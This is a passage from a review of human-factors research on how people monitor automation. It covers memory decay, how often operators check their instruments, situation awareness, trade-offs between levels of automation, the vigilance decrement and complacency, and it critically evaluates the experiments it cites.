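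The letter experiments probably exaggerate how fast real readings fade, because strings such as CHJ are meaningless, while aircraft, for example, have routes and relations to one another. Moray cites a study by Loftus in which air traffic controllers lost only 15% of status information in 15 seconds. In Moray's own study with Richards, memory for simple simulated radar displays began to fade rapidly only after about 12 seconds.

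Even when a person manages to keep readings in mind, doing so slows their other work. According to *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures*, each item held in memory slows responses on another task by about 43 milliseconds. Four readings would add about a sixth of a second to each response.

### Why a monitor needs to forget

Forgetting can also be useful, because someone who tracks a changing situation has to get rid of old values. In Venturino's fire engine experiment, the previous value was the most tempting wrong answer. Altmann and Gray, in *Managing Attention by Preparing to Forget*, argue that decay solves this problem. If the old value has already faded when the new one arrives, the new one will be stronger and the person will retrieve it first. They call this functional decay.

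Their evidence comes from an experiment in which people saw rows of digits such as 222222. They were instructed to judge either whether a row had more than five digits or whether the digit itself was greater than five. Each instruction appeared once and applied to the next 7 to 13 rows, so people had to remember it. They became slightly slower and less accurate over those rows, which suggests that the instruction was fading while they were still using it.

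Every use of a memory strengthens it, so Altmann and Gray then asked how strong a memory must be at the start to keep fading while a person uses it. They measured strength as the logarithm of the retrieval odds in Schoppek's model, ln(2n / √T), where n is the total number of uses and T is the memory's age.

If a person rehearses a new instruction E times on seeing it and then retrieves it once for each of R rows, the strength of the memory is ln(2(E + R) / √R), with age measured in rows. The strength falls until R equals E and then rises, because the retrievals then strengthen the memory faster than age weakens it. An average run is ten rows and takes about five seconds. For the instruction to fade throughout such a run, the person needs to rehearse it about ten times at the start, which takes about one second at a tenth of a second per rehearsal.

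Altmann and Gray estimate that people actually spent about 0.97 seconds on this. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate covers all the time people spent on the instruction screen, including reading the instruction and pressing a key. Lemaire and Portrat also mention a rival to decay, a model in which people actively weaken memories they no longer need.

Altmann and Gray say their numbers could be off by a factor of two, but memorizing a new value may still take a lot of concentration. Someone who had to memorize six values that each changed every five seconds would need six seconds of concentration every five seconds. If values change faster than the old ones fade, the person may also lose track of which is current.

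### How often to look

In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders borrowed a rule from communications engineering to work out how often a person should look at an instrument. The bandwidth of a signal, W, is the frequency of its fastest fluctuations. To reconstruct the signal from samples, an observer needs at least 2W samples per second. A gauge whose fastest swings take ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second, so the observer should look at it at least every five seconds.

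In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) explain that W looks per second are enough for someone who can also see how fast the pointer is moving. They describe Senders's experiment, in which five high school students watched six dials and reported when a pointer crossed a limit. The table compares Senders's rule with a line fitted to how often the students looked.

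| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks per second by the rule | Longest gap by the rule | Students' looks per second | Students' average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 16.7 s | 0.20 | 5.1 s |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 10.0 s | 0.21 | 4.8 s |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 4.2 s | 0.25 | 3.9 s |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.5 s | 0.30 | 3.3 s |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.6 s | 0.38 | 2.7 s |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.0 s | 0.47 | 2.1 s |
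| All six | 2.40 | | 1.81 | |

The rule requires 2.4 looks per second across the six dials. Moray cites a simulator study in which pilots' looks lasted about 0.4 seconds each. At that length, the looks would take up 0.96 seconds of every second. If each look lasted half a second, they would take 1.2 seconds of every second, and the monitor could not keep up.

Forgetting makes this worse, because the rule allows almost 17 seconds between looks at the slowest dial. By then, a busy person may have forgotten the last reading and be unable to tell whether the pointer has moved. If the monitor instead returns to the two slowest dials every six seconds, the total rises to about 2.6 looks per second, and there is no longer enough time for them all, even if each look is quick.

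In a slow industrial plant, how often an operator must check each gauge could depend on memory rather than bandwidth. Twenty gauges, each with a bandwidth of 0.01 Hz, need checking only every 50 seconds. If each reading takes one second, the operator can check them all in 20 seconds and has the other 30 free. But if the operator must return to each gauge within 15 seconds to remember its last value, twenty gauges are too many, and even fifteen would leave no time for anything else. In general, the number of gauges multiplied by the time per reading must be less than the time a reading lasts in memory.

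Some displays take much longer than a second to read. Moray and Richards recorded once a second where radar operators were looking. Operators seldom looked at the tote board, which held a lot of information and was hard to read, but when they did, there was a 69% chance that they would still be looking at it a second later. Compounded over four seconds, that gives a 23% chance that they would still be looking, compared with about 3% for the fighter on the radar display. They could miss anything that happened elsewhere in those four seconds. An operator who looks away early avoids that risk but may have to act on a poor reading.

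Moray points out a similar conflict over when to make a decision. A monitor who needs several looks to judge a noisy reading forgets the early ones while collecting the later ones, so there should be a best moment to decide. As an invented example, suppose the first look provides 10 units of information, each further look provides half as much as the one before, and a fifth of what the monitor has gathered fades between looks. The monitor then has 10 units after one look, 13 after two, 12.9 after three and 11.6 after four, so the best time to decide is after the second look.

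Moray cites two studies that suggest such a best moment exists. He also reports that people generally wait too long and ask for more information than they need, so they may often miss that moment. They also give too much weight to the earliest evidence, even though they should remember it least. Perhaps they remember the conclusion they drew from it after forgetting the evidence.

### Where people depart from the rule

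In an earlier experiment, Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. They followed the rule well, looking at each dial slightly more than 2W times per second. The students with six dials looked at the slow ones too often and the fast ones too rarely. They also looked less often overall, about 1.8 times per second compared with 3.1 for the four-dial group, although the bandwidths add up to 1.2 in both experiments and the rule therefore gives the same total.

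Senders suggested that people may have gone back to the slow dials because they forgot where the pointers were. The students' gaps of about five seconds are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment. Students looked at the fast dials much more often than at the slow ones when the fast dials were in the middle, but the difference shrank by more than half when the fast dials were at the edges. The dials had the same six bandwidths in both layouts, so at least part of the departure from the rule seems to come from the effort of moving the eyes.

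People also look at irregular intervals. The students in this study were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement drew their eyes even to dials that were usually slow. Moray had taken Senders's results as a sign that people slowly build an unconscious model of how each instrument behaves. But Eisma and colleagues' students had only 20 seconds of practice and behaved much like Senders's, who had at least ten hours. They probably relied more on peripheral vision, which would help less on a panel too wide to take in at once.

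Looking often did not guarantee good detection. The students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the rule requires, yet they responded within half a second to only 31% of its crossings, compared with at least 47% for every other dial. Some of these failures may have been timing errors, since it is hard to tell exactly when a slow pointer crosses a line.

Moray worried that experienced operators might gradually stop checking a signal that almost never shows anything of interest. They would then miss a failure because they had not looked, even if their memory was good.

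## Do people who watch a task know less than people who do it?

In laboratory experiments, people who have been watching automation often do worse when it fails than people who were doing the task, but they don't always know less. Doing a task can provide information that someone watching never gets, and it forces people to work out what that information means. But it also takes up time that someone watching can spend looking around. The balance between these effects differs from task to task, which probably explains why some of the experiments have opposite results.

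### Controllers and monitors as failure detectors

Kessel and Wickens (1982) compared the two roles directly in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Eighteen students took part in a task where a cursor had to follow a moving target on a screen. Controllers moved the cursor with a joystick, while monitors watched a simulated autopilot move it.

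Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model*, an earlier conference report, describes the procedure. About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer changed how the cursor responded to the joystick. Normally the joystick mostly set the cursor's speed, but after the change it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, so whoever was steering had to start each correction earlier. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't pull it within six seconds, the system gradually returned to normal.

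Each student took part in two three-day periods. One group controlled and then monitored, another monitored and then controlled, and a third monitored in both periods. The first day of each period was for training, and the students did 15 test trials on each of the remaining two days.

During the first three days, the controllers detected the changes faster and more accurately than the monitors. More surprisingly, after the switch, students who had been controlling were better monitors than students who were new to monitoring, while the group that monitored throughout did not improve in its second three days. Monitoring experience gave new controllers only a small advantage, which disappeared after one day of testing.

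Kessel and Wickens thought that controllers detected failures partly by feel. When the cursor starts to respond differently, a controller has to move the joystick differently and can notice the change in their own movements. But feel cannot explain why former controllers were better monitors, because by then the autopilot was steering. They must have learned something about how the system behaved that they could also use when only watching, which Kessel and Wickens call an internal model. Their result supports Bainbridge's worry that operators who have never run a plant by hand will be worse at supervising it.

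*Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on failure detection, describes two further tests by the same researchers. In one, they compared a joystick with 520 grams of resistance to one with none. They expected controllers to do worse without the resistance, but the controllers did not. This counts against the idea that feel is important, though people can sense how far they have moved a hand even without resistance.

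In the other test, Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task. Mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. For controllers, it was the second tracking task that made detection worse. Arithmetic uses working memory, so this is some evidence that monitors need working memory to notice a failure. It is not conclusive, because Wickens and Kessel attributed the effect to perception and central processing together, and working memory is only part of that.

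A 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, which Gawron also describes, found the opposite in professional pilots. Fifteen pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see the runway. The autopilot controlled the plane's sideways path, its descent, both or neither, and sometimes one of the two failed. Pilots took longer to detect a failure in something they were controlling by hand than in something the autopilot was controlling, and they missed some of the failures under manual control altogether. They detected every failure under autopilot control.

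William Rouse suggested in 1981 how both results could be right. Controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough spare attention to use those cues. Otherwise it only adds work. A student following one target gets a cue from every movement of the joystick and has little else to do. A pilot landing blind has to read several instruments, and flying by hand leaves less time to read them. Gawron finds this explanation plausible, but the two studies also differed in the kind of failure, the equipment and the people, so they cannot confirm it.

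### Measuring what a monitor knows

A person can detect a failure quickly without knowing what is going on. Researchers measure situation awareness in three main ways, which depend on memory to different degrees.

The first method is to freeze the task. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the display and asks the participant questions such as where a vehicle was, which task was most urgent or what was about to happen. Endsley developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter can check the answers against the true state of the simulation, and can ask separately about what the participant perceived, understood and predicted.

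Freezing the task to question operators relies heavily on their memory. An operator who looks at the pressure reading whenever it is needed could do the job well and still be unable to report the pressure after the display goes blank. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the operator forgot the reading or never looked at it. Some researchers avoid part of this problem by leaving the display on and timing how long people take to answer.

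The second way is to ask people to rate their own awareness afterward. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate how much of their attention the situation demanded, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood what was happening. The overall score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

A harder task therefore lowers the score even if the person knows just as much. If two people each rate their understanding at 15 and their supply of attention at 18, but one rates the demand at 10 and the other at 16, their scores are 23 and 17. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a direct comparison in which freezing the task measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while ratings had more to do with their confidence. People can rate themselves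 without remembering particular readings, but they can't account for things they don't know they missed.

The third way is to make something happen and see whether people react. This requires the least memory and is closest to what matters in practice, but the result depends on how obvious the event is. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, which Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the plane, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the plane off course. A slow reaction can also mean that the person noticed the problem at once but could not decide what to do.

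### The expert system that failed

Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment is the main evidence that watching can reduce understanding without reducing awareness of the basic facts. People made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The system later failed, and they had to decide for themselves. MITRE, a US research organization, summarizes the five levels of automation they compared:

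- no automation, in which the person decides and acts
- decision support, in which the system makes suggestions but the person decides and acts
- "consensual" AI, in which the system decides and acts if the person agrees
- "monitored" AI, in which the system decides and acts unless the person vetoes it
- full automation, in which the person does nothing

After the failure, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide. They also had lower situation awareness, but only at the second of Endsley's three levels, understanding what the facts mean. They perceived the facts, which is the first level, about as well as the others did.

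Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for the out-of-the-loop problem, including lost skill, inattention, over-trust and changes in the feedback people receive. They concluded that the shift from active to passive processing most likely caused the lower awareness, because people who watched the system choose a route did not have to compare the options themselves.

Their data count against some of the other explanations. Inattention or poor feedback should have made people worse at reporting the facts. Lost skill is also an unlikely cause, because one experiment is too short for it. People's workload ratings apparently did not change with the level of automation, so the results are hard to attribute to boredom or overload.

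A memory problem is harder to exclude, because some of the monitors may have worked out what the facts meant and then forgotten it. Poor memory and passive processing overlap as explanations, because people remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. If deciding helps people partly by fixing the conclusion in long-term memory, passive processing leads to poor memory. The experiment also doesn't prove that poor understanding caused the slow decisions, since the level of automation could have affected each of them separately.

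Gawron describes a similar result from Kerstholt and Passenier's 2000 study of ship control. Thirty maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. Some had a fully automatic program that diagnosed the problem. Others had an interactive program that gave the same advice but made them enter readings from the affected systems first. Students with the automatic program took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed both programs, the students who had used the interactive one approached problems in a more structured way.

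That comparison is useful because the advice was the same. But the students with the interactive program had to look up the readings as well as think about them, so they may have learned more simply because they looked at more.

Leaving the final action to a person may also help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) describes an experiment with a simulated combat aircraft. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided when to release the weapon. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. A pilot who has to decide when to fire has a reason to keep following what the computer is doing.

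### When the monitors understood more

Four years after the navigation study, Endsley and Kaber reported an experiment in which automating decisions improved people's awareness (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999). Kaber and Endsley had described the same experiment in 1997. Thirty students watched colored boxes of different sizes move toward the center of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for each one that reached the center. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to choose which to target.

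The researchers divided the task into four jobs: monitoring the screen, generating possible plans, selecting a plan and carrying it out. They created ten levels of automation by assigning each job to the person, the computer or both. The levels included "batch processing," in which the person chose the boxes and queued them for the computer to eliminate, and full automation, in which the person did nothing.

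The students did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked questions.

As long as the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and choosing themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan. Generating plans jointly with the computer slowed them down.

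The level of automation did not significantly affect how well students perceived the facts or predicted what would happen. But they understood the priorities and the state of the tasks better when the computer selected the plan, or helped to select it, than when they worked by hand, which is the opposite of the result in the navigation study. Kaber and Endsley think this was because the students had less to do and could spend more time looking at the boxes.

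This is much like the difference between Kessel and Wickens's students and Ephrath and Curry's pilots. Making decisions is a good way to learn about a situation when there is time, but when boxes are rushing toward a deadline, every decision takes time that a person could have spent looking at the other boxes.

Better understanding did not always lead to a better takeover. At the level called "automated decision making," the students were among those who understood the situation best, yet they were slower to resume control and dealt with fewer boxes afterward, as did the students who used batch processing. At both levels the students lined up boxes in advance, and Kaber and Endsley suggest they were thinking about future boxes when the automation failed.

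The experiment probably understates the disadvantage of watching. A student who has to take over three times in ten minutes is likely to expect it, and has no time to get bored or rusty. The one-minute manual periods also gave everyone regular practice.

Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, tested whether it matters how much of the time automation is on. Thirty people did a similar control task while watching a gauge, with the automation on for anywhere from none of the time to all of it. The share of time had little effect on situation awareness or performance compared with the level of automation, but it did affect workload and how well people watched the gauge. What the machine takes over may therefore matter more than how much of the time it is on, at least in short laboratory sessions.

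### Eighteen experiments combined

The navigation and box experiments disagree, and most single experiments are too small to settle much. Onnasch and colleagues therefore combined 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test the routine-failure trade-off. This is the claim that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. They also call it the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

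Many of the studies did not report how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. Within each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by the result, giving conditions the same rank if their results did not differ significantly. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if the result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no overall trend. For example, if a study has three degrees of automation and only the highest gives significantly better performance than the other two, tau is 0.82.

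| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task while automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task after automation fails | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, average performance on the main task was better while the automation worked and worse after it failed, which supports the trade-off. Both trends were statistically significant. Situation awareness also tended to fall, but less consistently, getting worse in five studies, staying the same in four and improving in two.

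The correlations show only how consistently the results moved in one direction. A delay of half a second and a delay of a minute count equally if both are significant, and a small study that misses a real difference counts as finding none. So a designer cannot use the −0.34 to estimate how many seconds an operator will lose.

The failure result also comes from only nine studies. In five of them, people did worse after a failure if they had used more automation, in three there was little or no trend, and in one they did better. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment on air traffic control, the degree of automation made no difference to any of the six measures.

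Onnasch and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that the danger rises sharply when automation goes beyond gathering and analyzing information and starts choosing or carrying out actions. In the six studies that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, much stronger than the overall −0.34. Onnasch and colleagues explain this by the generation effect, since people who still choose their own actions keep their knowledge up to date. They therefore recommend keeping people involved in deciding and acting wherever a poor takeover would be a serious problem.

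The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six studies measured performance after the automation failed, and both came from a group that included Onnasch and Manzey, who also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary makes sense given the navigation study, but two studies from one group are not enough to establish it.

Seven studies in the same data measured both awareness and takeovers, which allows a rough test of whether poor awareness goes with poor takeovers. In three of them, including Endsley and Kiris's, both got worse with more automation. In another three, including Endsley and Kaber's, awareness did not fall and takeovers got no worse overall. The exception is an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in which takeovers got worse although awareness stayed the same. The overall pattern fits the idea that people take over badly because they know less, but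 seven studies are very few, and something else about the tasks could have affected both awareness and takeovers.

The way the studies measured awareness is also a problem. Onnasch and colleagues combined direct tests, such as freezing, with indirect signs, such as following wrong advice from the automation. Following wrong advice can come from too much trust as well as too little knowledge. People working without automation cannot make this mistake, so counting it may exaggerate the loss of awareness compared with manual work.

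Of the 18 studies, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and only three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three studies are probably too few to show such an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict how people perform in complex workplaces.

More automation can be worth having even if the trade-off is steep. Onnasch and colleagues cite the rule that designers should weigh the benefit of automation while it works against the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability. As an invented example, suppose that extra automation saves $10 an hour but makes each failure $5,000 more expensive. The automation is worth having if it fails once every 1,000 hours, because the extra cost averages $5 an hour, but not if it fails once every 200 hours, when the extra cost averages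 $25 an hour. This calculation works less well when a failure can kill people, and a designer may not know the failure rate of a new system.

### Submarines, drones and cars

Later experiments have found that people can lose awareness without performing worse when they take over. *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft, 2017) reports three of them. Participants kept track of the vessels around a simulated submarine, using automation that gathered and analyzed information but left the decisions to them.

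People who had the automation on continuously performed better and reported less workload than people without it, but their situation awareness was worse. Their performance did not suffer significantly when they had to go back to doing everything by hand, as Onnasch and colleagues' boundary would predict, since they were still making the decisions. However, their poorer awareness made them do worse on a task that was never automated but required similar processing. A monitor's poorer knowledge can therefore hurt performance even if the automation never fails.

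Recent work on automated vehicles has focused more on how to inform the person supervising. Wang and colleagues had 18 postgraduate students and research staff monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on the one they were watching. Hazards could come from eight positions around the car and 14 around the drone, at three heights. Participants got information from camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was, or both.

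People rated their awareness lower with the drone than with the car. They reported that the drone demanded more attention and that they understood the situation less well, but they did not report having less attention to give. Some of the drop in the overall score therefore reflects a harder task rather than poorer knowledge.

Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the cameras alone, even when the screens were off and they had only the vest. The vest may well have been a better guide to the hazards, since it pointed directly at them. But someone who feels three clear vibrations and sees nothing could also feel well informed while knowing very little about the scene. Wang and colleagues chose ratings because the trials were too short to interrupt. Nobody drove or flew by hand, so the study cannot show whether people know less when they supervise a vehicle than when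 they drive it.

Studies of real and simulated driving that do make this comparison disagree. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more once the automation was on, but in others this was not clear. Workload results were also mixed, with some studies finding about the same workload as in manual driving. Drivers who look away will know less about the road than drivers who steer, but the cause is inattention rather than passive processing.

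## Is working memory the cause, or does attention fail first?

In the laboratory, people who miss an automation failure often seem never to have perceived it, so lapses of attention explain most of these misses better than forgetting does. Working memory still matters when people can recognize a failure only by comparing a reading with something they remember. People with more working memory capacity also tend to supervise automation better, but tests of capacity partly measure how well people can keep their attention on a task.

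If working memory is the bottleneck, performance should get worse when people have more values to remember or a second task that uses memory, and people with a larger capacity should do better. The length of the watch should matter much less, because a display with 16 aircraft puts the same load on memory in the second hour as in the first. If attention is the bottleneck, performance should depend on how long people have been watching, how often events occur and how much they trust the machine. They should also sometimes miss failures that are in plain view.

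These predictions overlap a little, since a tired person may hold less in mind, and a heavy memory load leaves less attention for the display. The most useful experiments change either memory load or attention and keep the other the same.

### Long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British radar operators were missing German submarines. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* explains that the aim was to find the best length for a shift. Mackworth built a "clock test" in which a six-inch pointer moved around a dial in regular jumps, and participants had to report its occasional double jumps. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

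Memory is an unlikely cause of the decrement on the clock test. The person only has to remember what a normal jump looks like, which never changes. A pause also seems to help. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, describes an early study in which people responded more and more slowly over 40 to 50 minutes but improved after an interruption.

Many real faults stay on the display until someone deals with them, unlike a double jump, which is over in an instant. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, tested whether people also get worse at finding signals that last. They had 48 male students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. About every three minutes, the altitude beside one aircraft changed to 999 and stayed that way for up to a minute. The students missed only one of the 1,920 signals.

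The students took longer to find the signals when the screen was more crowded, averaging 2.5 seconds with four aircraft, 3.7 with eight and 7.6 with 16. Only those with 16 aircraft slowed down during the session. Their longest response times rose from an average of 17 seconds in the first half hour to 23 in the last, while their shortest times did not change significantly.

Thackray and colleagues took this as a sign of lapses, meaning that the students were alert most of the time but stopped paying attention more often or for longer as the session went on. The students sometimes closed their eyes, but only for about 2.4 seconds at a time, which is too short to explain the longest delays. But a slower scan of the screen would produce the same pattern, because people who scan slowly will still sometimes be looking at the right aircraft when its altitude changes, so their shortest times stay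 short.

The number of aircraft had an effect because more aircraft meant more places to look. The students had nothing to remember, since anyone can recognize 999 without knowing the previous altitude.

In 1966, Howell, Johnston and Goldstein reported a larger decline in a task that did require some memory, because people had to notice when a symbol appeared or disappeared. With 32 symbols on the screen and 36 changes an hour, the average detection time rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. According to Thackray and colleagues, the decline on crowded screens disappeared when changes came at least twice as often. The number of symbols stayed the same, so memory load doesn't explain why the decline disappeared. People probably kept looking more carefully because they found changes more often.

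Giving people a decision to make may also hold their attention. In a 1961 study by Adams and colleagues, people who only had to report that a symbol had changed got worse over three hours, while those who also had to say what kind of change it was and where did not. This fits Endsley and Kiris's view that passive processing is part of the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Looking without noticing

*An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1988) comes closest to testing memory against attention. Forty-eight students watched 16 aircraft on two flight paths for two hours. Sometimes three X's replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. At other times, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which the students could find only by comparing altitudes. Each path had eight aircraft, making 28 pairs to compare.

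After finding a matching pair, the students had to decide whether the two aircraft were flying toward each other. If not, they had to leave the pair alone and remember that they had already dealt with it. Responding to the same pair again within the next minute counted as a memory error.

| Type of error | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a matching pair | 4% | 13% |
| Responded to a pair twice | 4% | 3% |
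| Made a mistake in the procedure | 2% | 4% |
| Made the wrong decision about a pair | 2% | 1% |

Only the increase in missed pairs was statistically significant. The students also took longer to find the pairs, averaging 28.8 seconds in the last half hour, up from 19.8 in the first. They never missed the X's and did not become significantly slower at finding them.

A camera filmed the students' faces, and for 40 of the 98 missed pairs, the tape showed their eyes for the whole 90 seconds the pair was on screen. In 39 of these 40 cases, the student's eyes were open and scanning the display. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that the decline was specific to attention, since memory errors had not increased and the students had not stopped looking.

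That conclusion goes slightly too far. The memory test measured whether students remembered their own decision for a minute. To find a matching pair, a student has to hold one altitude in mind while reading the next, and the experiment didn't test that kind of memory separately. A student who reads 350 beside one aircraft and forgets it before reaching another aircraft at 350 would also miss the match, despite having looked at both.

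Johnston, Howell and Goldstein found that lapses of attention caused most of the decline in a similar task, and that the lapses did not seem to do more harm in tasks that required more memory. But Thackray and Touchstone compared three studies that each used 16 aircraft and found that detection slowed more over time when people had to compare aircraft with each other than when they only had to check each altitude against fixed limits or look for 999. Attention may therefore fail first in the tasks that need the most mental work, including work that uses memory. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the three studies used different people.

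### Trusting a reliable system

Someone monitoring automation can also stop checking it because it seems to be working well. Complacency means checking a reliable automated system less than its failures warrant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on it. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

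Some people monitored an automated routine that caught a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the percentage switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were much worse at catching the routine's failures than people in the switching group.

This is good evidence against a pure memory explanation, because both groups had the same displays to watch and the same other tasks. They differed in how predictably their automation behaved, and people whose automation kept changing apparently had more reason to check it.

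When people had no other tasks, they detected failures very well, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. The other tasks would have loaded both memory and attention, so this comparison alone does not separate the two explanations. But memory load doesn't explain why constant reliability made a difference only when people were busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention.

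Eye movements support the idea that people check less. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several studies in which people looked at the raw information less often when automation was on than when they did the task by hand.

Checking less often is not necessarily a mistake, though. A person who has to steer, manage fuel and watch a reliable machine should spend less time on the machine than on the steering. To show that people check too little, an experimenter must first work out how much checking would be best, for example with a rule like the one Senders used for dials. A low detection rate can also result from doing the other tasks well.

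Most of these experiments include many failures, which remind people that the automation can fail. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once. This is closer to real automation, which may work for months between failures. People were less likely to catch the failure when it came late in the session than early, and less likely when they had other tasks. The late failure required no more memory than the early one, so the memory explanation is less plausible.

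### Wandering minds

People's minds can wander even when they have nothing else to do. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested whether this happens more when automation is reliable. Sixteen employees of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, supervised an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side for 40% of the obstacle clusters on one day and 7% on another. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been.

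People trusted the reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9 for the unreliable one, but they were not significantly more likely to think about something unrelated to the task when using it. Unrelated thoughts did increase with time, from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes of a session to 47% in the last ten.

The title calls mind wandering "independent" of reliability, which is a strong conclusion from 16 people. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may take longer to develop than a session of under an hour allows. Still, the result agrees with the 1993 experiment, where reliability did not affect detection when monitoring was people's only task. Complacency and mind wandering may therefore be different problems. Trust could affect which task gets people's attention when they are busy, while in a quiet session their minds wander whether or not they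 trust the machine.

People whose minds had wandered rated the task as less demanding, had narrower pupils and blinked more often. This suggests that they were taking in less of what was on the screen, but it doesn't show that they missed more failures. People caught about nine in ten of the autopilot's errors overall, and none of the reports that came soon after an action followed a missed collision warning.

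If mind wandering does keep people from taking in information, it could also harm their understanding later. Smallwood and colleagues proposed a "cascading model of inattention" to explain why people understand less of a text when their minds wander. In this model, a reader who misses details builds a poor picture of the situation, which makes the text harder to follow and lets attention drift further. Someone monitoring automation could go through the same cycle and end up with gaps in knowledge that looked like memory failures but had started with attention.

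Psychologists disagree about why attention fails. Some think that monitoring is demanding and stressful and gradually wears people out, a group of theories that *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls resource depletion. Others think that it gives people too little to do, so they get bored and their minds wander. Warm, Dember and Hancock rejected this second view in 1996, calling underload "a myth".

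Task disengagement and reduced vigilance may occur together and affect the eyes differently. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 people as they supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a large change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and the person had to judge whether it went in the same direction (up or down) as the previous change. The researchers used long waits between changes to make people disengage from the task, and the length of the session to reduce their vigilance.

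People responded more slowly after longer waits, but only by about a quarter of a second between the shortest wait and the longest. They did not get slower as the session went on, though a break in the middle may have helped.

During long waits, people moved their eyes less often and looked at each place for longer. Later in the session, they blinked more often and for longer, and looked at each place more briefly. Ficarella and colleagues conclude that disengagement and reduced vigilance are distinct states. However, they never asked people what they were thinking about, so they inferred disengagement from the length of the wait. The eye measures also predicted performance poorly. A statistical model using the eye data from just before a change could tell whether a person was about to respond quickly or slowly at best 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

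The accuracy of the answers is more relevant to memory, because to judge a change correctly, people had to remember the direction of the last one, sometimes for a minute and a half. If they had been forgetting it, accuracy should have fallen as the waits got longer, but it stayed at about 90%. This is only modest evidence against forgetting, because a single direction is easy to rehearse. The researchers also excluded trials where people gave no answer, which were at least one in ten.

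### Missing a signal or deciding not to report it

A person who perceives a strange reading may still fail to report it. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell faults from normal readings, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a fault.

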